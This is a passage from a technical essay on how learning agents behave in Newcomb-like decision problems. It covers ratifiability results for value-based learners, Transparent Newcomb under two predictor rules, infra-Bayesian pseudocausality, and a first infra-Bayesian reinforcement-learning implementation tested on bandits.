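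Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, its limit is strongly ratifiable on the states the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner comes to choose the actions it rates highest and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the estimates become accurate only for actions the learner tries infinitely often, the limit is weakly ratifiable but may not be strongly ratifiable.

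The loss can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In one of their examples, the first of two actions always pays 1 more than the second, but both payments fall by 100 times the squared difference between the first action's probability and 0.5. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5 per round. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action and earns −24 per round.

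Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the man will choose. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action never mixes evenly, so if it keeps exploring, its policy cannot converge. Learners that gradually become more decisive sometimes do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on an uneven version of the problem, in which going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is both ratifiable and best. It reliably learned this policy if it became decisive slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with only one ratifiable policy, and even this kind of learner drifts away from it.

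### A learner in front of an empty box

Bell and colleagues don't discuss Transparent Newcomb, but their theorem is easy to apply to it. Suppose the predictor follows rule B and fills the large box with the same probability that the learner's policy would leave the small box if it saw the large one empty. The most profitable policy then leaves the small box when the large one is empty and takes both when the large one is full.

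Whenever the learner finds the large box empty, taking the small one pays $1,000 and leaving it pays nothing, whatever the learner's policy. So if it keeps trying both actions in both situations, the only policy it can settle on is taking both boxes every time, which earns $1,000.

Suppose the learner starts with the winning policy and tries the other action 10% of the time in each situation. It finds a full box in nine rounds out of ten and averages $900,820. When the large box is empty, it sometimes tries taking the $1,000, finds that this beats getting nothing, and makes it a habit. The predictor then fills the large box in only one round out of ten, and the learner's average drops to $100,900. As the learner experiments less, its average falls towards $1,000. Each change improved its results in the situation where it made the change, but also made a full box rarer.

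Nothing in the learner's experience connects the loss with the choice that caused it. The predictor responds to the learner's current policy, not its past acts, so walking away from an empty box in one round doesn't fill the box in the next. A predictor who extrapolated from the learner's record would be easier to learn from. If she filled the box whenever the learner had walked away from the last empty one it saw, then walking away once would cost $1,000 and bring in $1,001,000 in the next round. An ordinary learner that gave enough weight to future rewards could discover this, because the act would cause the later reward.

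The theorem covers only states that the learner visits infinitely often, so the winning policy can still persist in a narrow case. Suppose the learner holds that policy because it started with the false belief that taking the small box when the large one is empty would lose it money. If it experiments with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, the predictor leaves the large box empty with probability 1/*t*, and the learner then tries the small box with probability 1/*t*. Both happen in round *t* with probability 1/*t*², and the chance that they never happen together from round 100 onwards is exactly 99%. The learner will probably keep finding a full box, never have the experience that would correct its belief, and so keep the policy, which is only weakly ratifiable where the box is empty.

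Under rule A, a learner is more easily drawn away from the winning policy. While following it, the learner sees a full large box in every round and leaves the small one. If it tries taking both even once, it finds that doing so pays $1,000 more.

### Learning from the rewards of whole policies

A learner could estimate the value of each policy rather than each action. Under rule B, it might follow each of the four strategies for a hundred rounds and compare the totals. If a perfect predictor responds to the learner's current policy, the learner would average $1,001,000 with the winning strategy and $1,000 by always taking both boxes. These strategies differ only in what they prescribe when the large box is empty, so the learner would discover the value of the winning strategy's prescription for that case without ever carrying it out.

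Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind learn to choose the best of the policies they consider. They also mention methods that predict a policy's value from a description of the policy. In principle, these methods avoid the failures of value-based learners, but Bell and colleagues think it remains to be seen how practical they are. One obstacle is the huge number of policies, and another is that the trial has to influence the forecast. If the predictor examined the learner only once, before the trials began, taking both boxes would always earn more during the trials.

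A learner that rates single acts therefore reaches the same conclusion about an off-path choice as someone who considers only the open options, while a learner that rates policies reaches the policy view's conclusion. Since someone has to decide which kind of learner to build, we cannot use the success of either kind to determine which view of rational choice is correct.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal problems

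*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow a set of probability distributions without assigning a probability to each one, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen. The agent compares policies by their worst case within that set and chooses the best.

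The theory sorts decision problems by how outcomes depend on the agent. In a *causal* problem, outcomes depend only on the acts the agent performs. In an *acausal* problem, they may depend on its policy in any way, including on choices it has no chance of facing. *Pseudocausal* problems lie in between. They allow predictors, but an agent with a worse policy must have some chance of doing something that an agent with the best policy would not.

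*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives the exact condition. Let ν be the problem and νπ the probabilities it gives to each history of observations and acts when the agent follows π. Let *C*π\* be the set of histories in which every act is the one that π\* would have chosen at that point. The problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that, for every policy π,

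if supp(νπ) ⊆ *C*π\*, then π is optimal too.

Here supp(νπ) is the set of histories that have probability above zero under π. So if every action an agent might take is what the best policy would have done in its place, the agent does as well as possible.

The condition resembles the ordinary rule about off-path choices, under which two strategies earn the same if they agree wherever one of them goes. But the condition requires equal earnings only if they agree along the path of the agent that earns less. Under rule B, the winning strategy and the strategy of always taking both boxes agree along the winner's path, where the large box is full, yet they earn very different amounts. Rule B is still pseudocausal because the two strategies disagree along the loser's path, where the loser takes $1,000 from beside an empty box and the winner would have left it.

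With a perfect predictor, the test sorts the main cases like this:

| Problem | Best policy | What an agent with a worse policy does | Pseudocausal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, rule B | Leave the small box if the large one is empty, take both if it is full | Always taking both: finds an empty box and takes the $1,000 | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuses when the coin lands tails | Yes |
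| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pays when the letter comes | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, rule A | Leave the small box if the large one is full | Always taking both: finds an empty box and takes the $1,000, as an agent with the best policy might | No |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Stays in the desert and has nothing to decide | No |
| The game with L and R | (L, b) | (L, a): plays L | No |

The post covers counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and both versions of Transparent Newcomb. The verdicts on the hitchhiker and the game with L and R follow from the definition. Alexander Appel, one of the theory's developers, has said that counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal while Transparent Newcomb needs the acausal class. Under this definition, his claim about Transparent Newcomb holds for rule A but not for rule B.

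The dividing line is almost the reverse of the one Gauthier drew between assurances and threats. His revised account supports the hitchhiker's promise and the plan that wins under rule A, but rejects the plan that wins under rule B. An agent that won't give a useful assurance never reaches the situation where it would have broken its word, so others can't observe what it would do there, but they can observe an agent that won't make a threat, because it has to give way.

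### What the infra-Bayesian learner does

The learner in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* doesn't know which policy the predictor has forecast, and it assigns no probabilities to the possible forecasts. It judges each of its own policies by the forecast that would be worst for that policy. If the learner's actions contradict the forecast, the model treats the outcome as logically impossible and assigns it zero loss, the same as the best possible outcome.

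Under rule B, this leads to the winning strategy. The worst case for an agent with that strategy is that the predictor expects it to take the small box when the large one is empty. She would then leave the large box empty, but the agent would contradict her forecast by walking away from both boxes. The correct forecast is the only one the agent cannot contradict, and it brings the agent $1,001,000.

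Under rule A, the same reasoning fails. Suppose the agent plans to leave the small box behind whatever it sees, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes if the large one is full. She leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets nothing. Because the agent never sees a full box, its behavior can't show that her prediction was wrong. Taking the small box whenever the large one is empty guarantees at least $1,000, so a learning agent prefers that policy. It comes to expect an empty box every time, and what it would do with a full one no longer affects the payoff it expects.

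A small error rate can fix this. Suppose the predictor fills the large box with probability ε even when she expects the agent to take both. An agent she has misjudged then occasionally sees a full box and contradicts her forecast by leaving the small one. The weight of the possibility that she misjudges the agent in every round shrinks to (1 − ε)ⁿ after *n* rounds. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 0.005% after 1,000. Over enough rounds, the learner's best policy is to take the small box if the large one is empty and leave it if the large one is full, which is also the best policy for the real problem.

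The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Against a predictor as accurate as the one in Bomb, the agent would need about a trillion trillion rounds, so even a fallible predictor can be of no practical help to the learner. In a single round of the model, taking the small box and leaving it are equally good when the large box is full, provided the agent would take the small box if the large one were empty.

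The predictor's errors help the value-based learner abandon the best policy under rule B, whereas they help the infra-Bayesian learner find it under rule A. With a perfect predictor, a value-based learner that experimented with probability 1/*t* would probably never learn that the $1,000 beside an empty box was worth taking. If the predictor leaves the box empty by mistake in 1% of rounds, the learner keeps returning to that situation and is certain to try the small box eventually, though on the 1/*t* schedule the wait would be astronomically long. A learner that kept experimenting in 10% of cases would try it about once in a thousand rounds because of the predictor's errors alone.

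A theorem in the post covers pseudocausal problems in general, for agents that play repeated rounds. As the agent gives more weight to later rounds, the best result in the learner's model approaches the best result in the real problem, and policies that are nearly optimal in the model become nearly optimal in reality. The theorem assumes that the learner's hypotheses already include a model of the right kind. It also has little bearing on Nesov's original mugging, because the agent there meets Omega only once.

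### The first implementation

Most work on infra-Bayesianism has been mathematical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, whose Newcomb experiment gave the threshold of 55%, reports the first working implementation. The program works out the worst case for each policy on a list and follows the one whose worst case is best. In Newcomb's problem it chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But it had been given the complete payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so, as the paper notes, it had nothing to learn. The experiment therefore tests whether the program chooses well when it is given a full description of the problem. The paper reports that the same approach finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

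The experiments in which the program did learn involved no predictor. In one, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 30% and 70%, without knowing which was which. In a "risky" world, playing the better machine also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program assigned no specific probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian programs each started with one. When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian program started with a probability of only 1%, its median loss compared with the best policy was about 610. The infra-Bayesian program lost 9.6, exactly as much as a Bayesian program that started with the right probability. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian program's caution made it lose 39.6, while a Bayesian program that started with the right probability lost 0.4.

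These results are more relevant to caution under uncertainty than to off-path choices. The implementation handles only *stateless* problems, in which the agent faces the same situation every time and sees nothing beforehand that could change its choice. Transparent Newcomb needs at least two situations, one with the box full and one with it empty, and the tests included neither version. The researchers list multi-step problems as future work.
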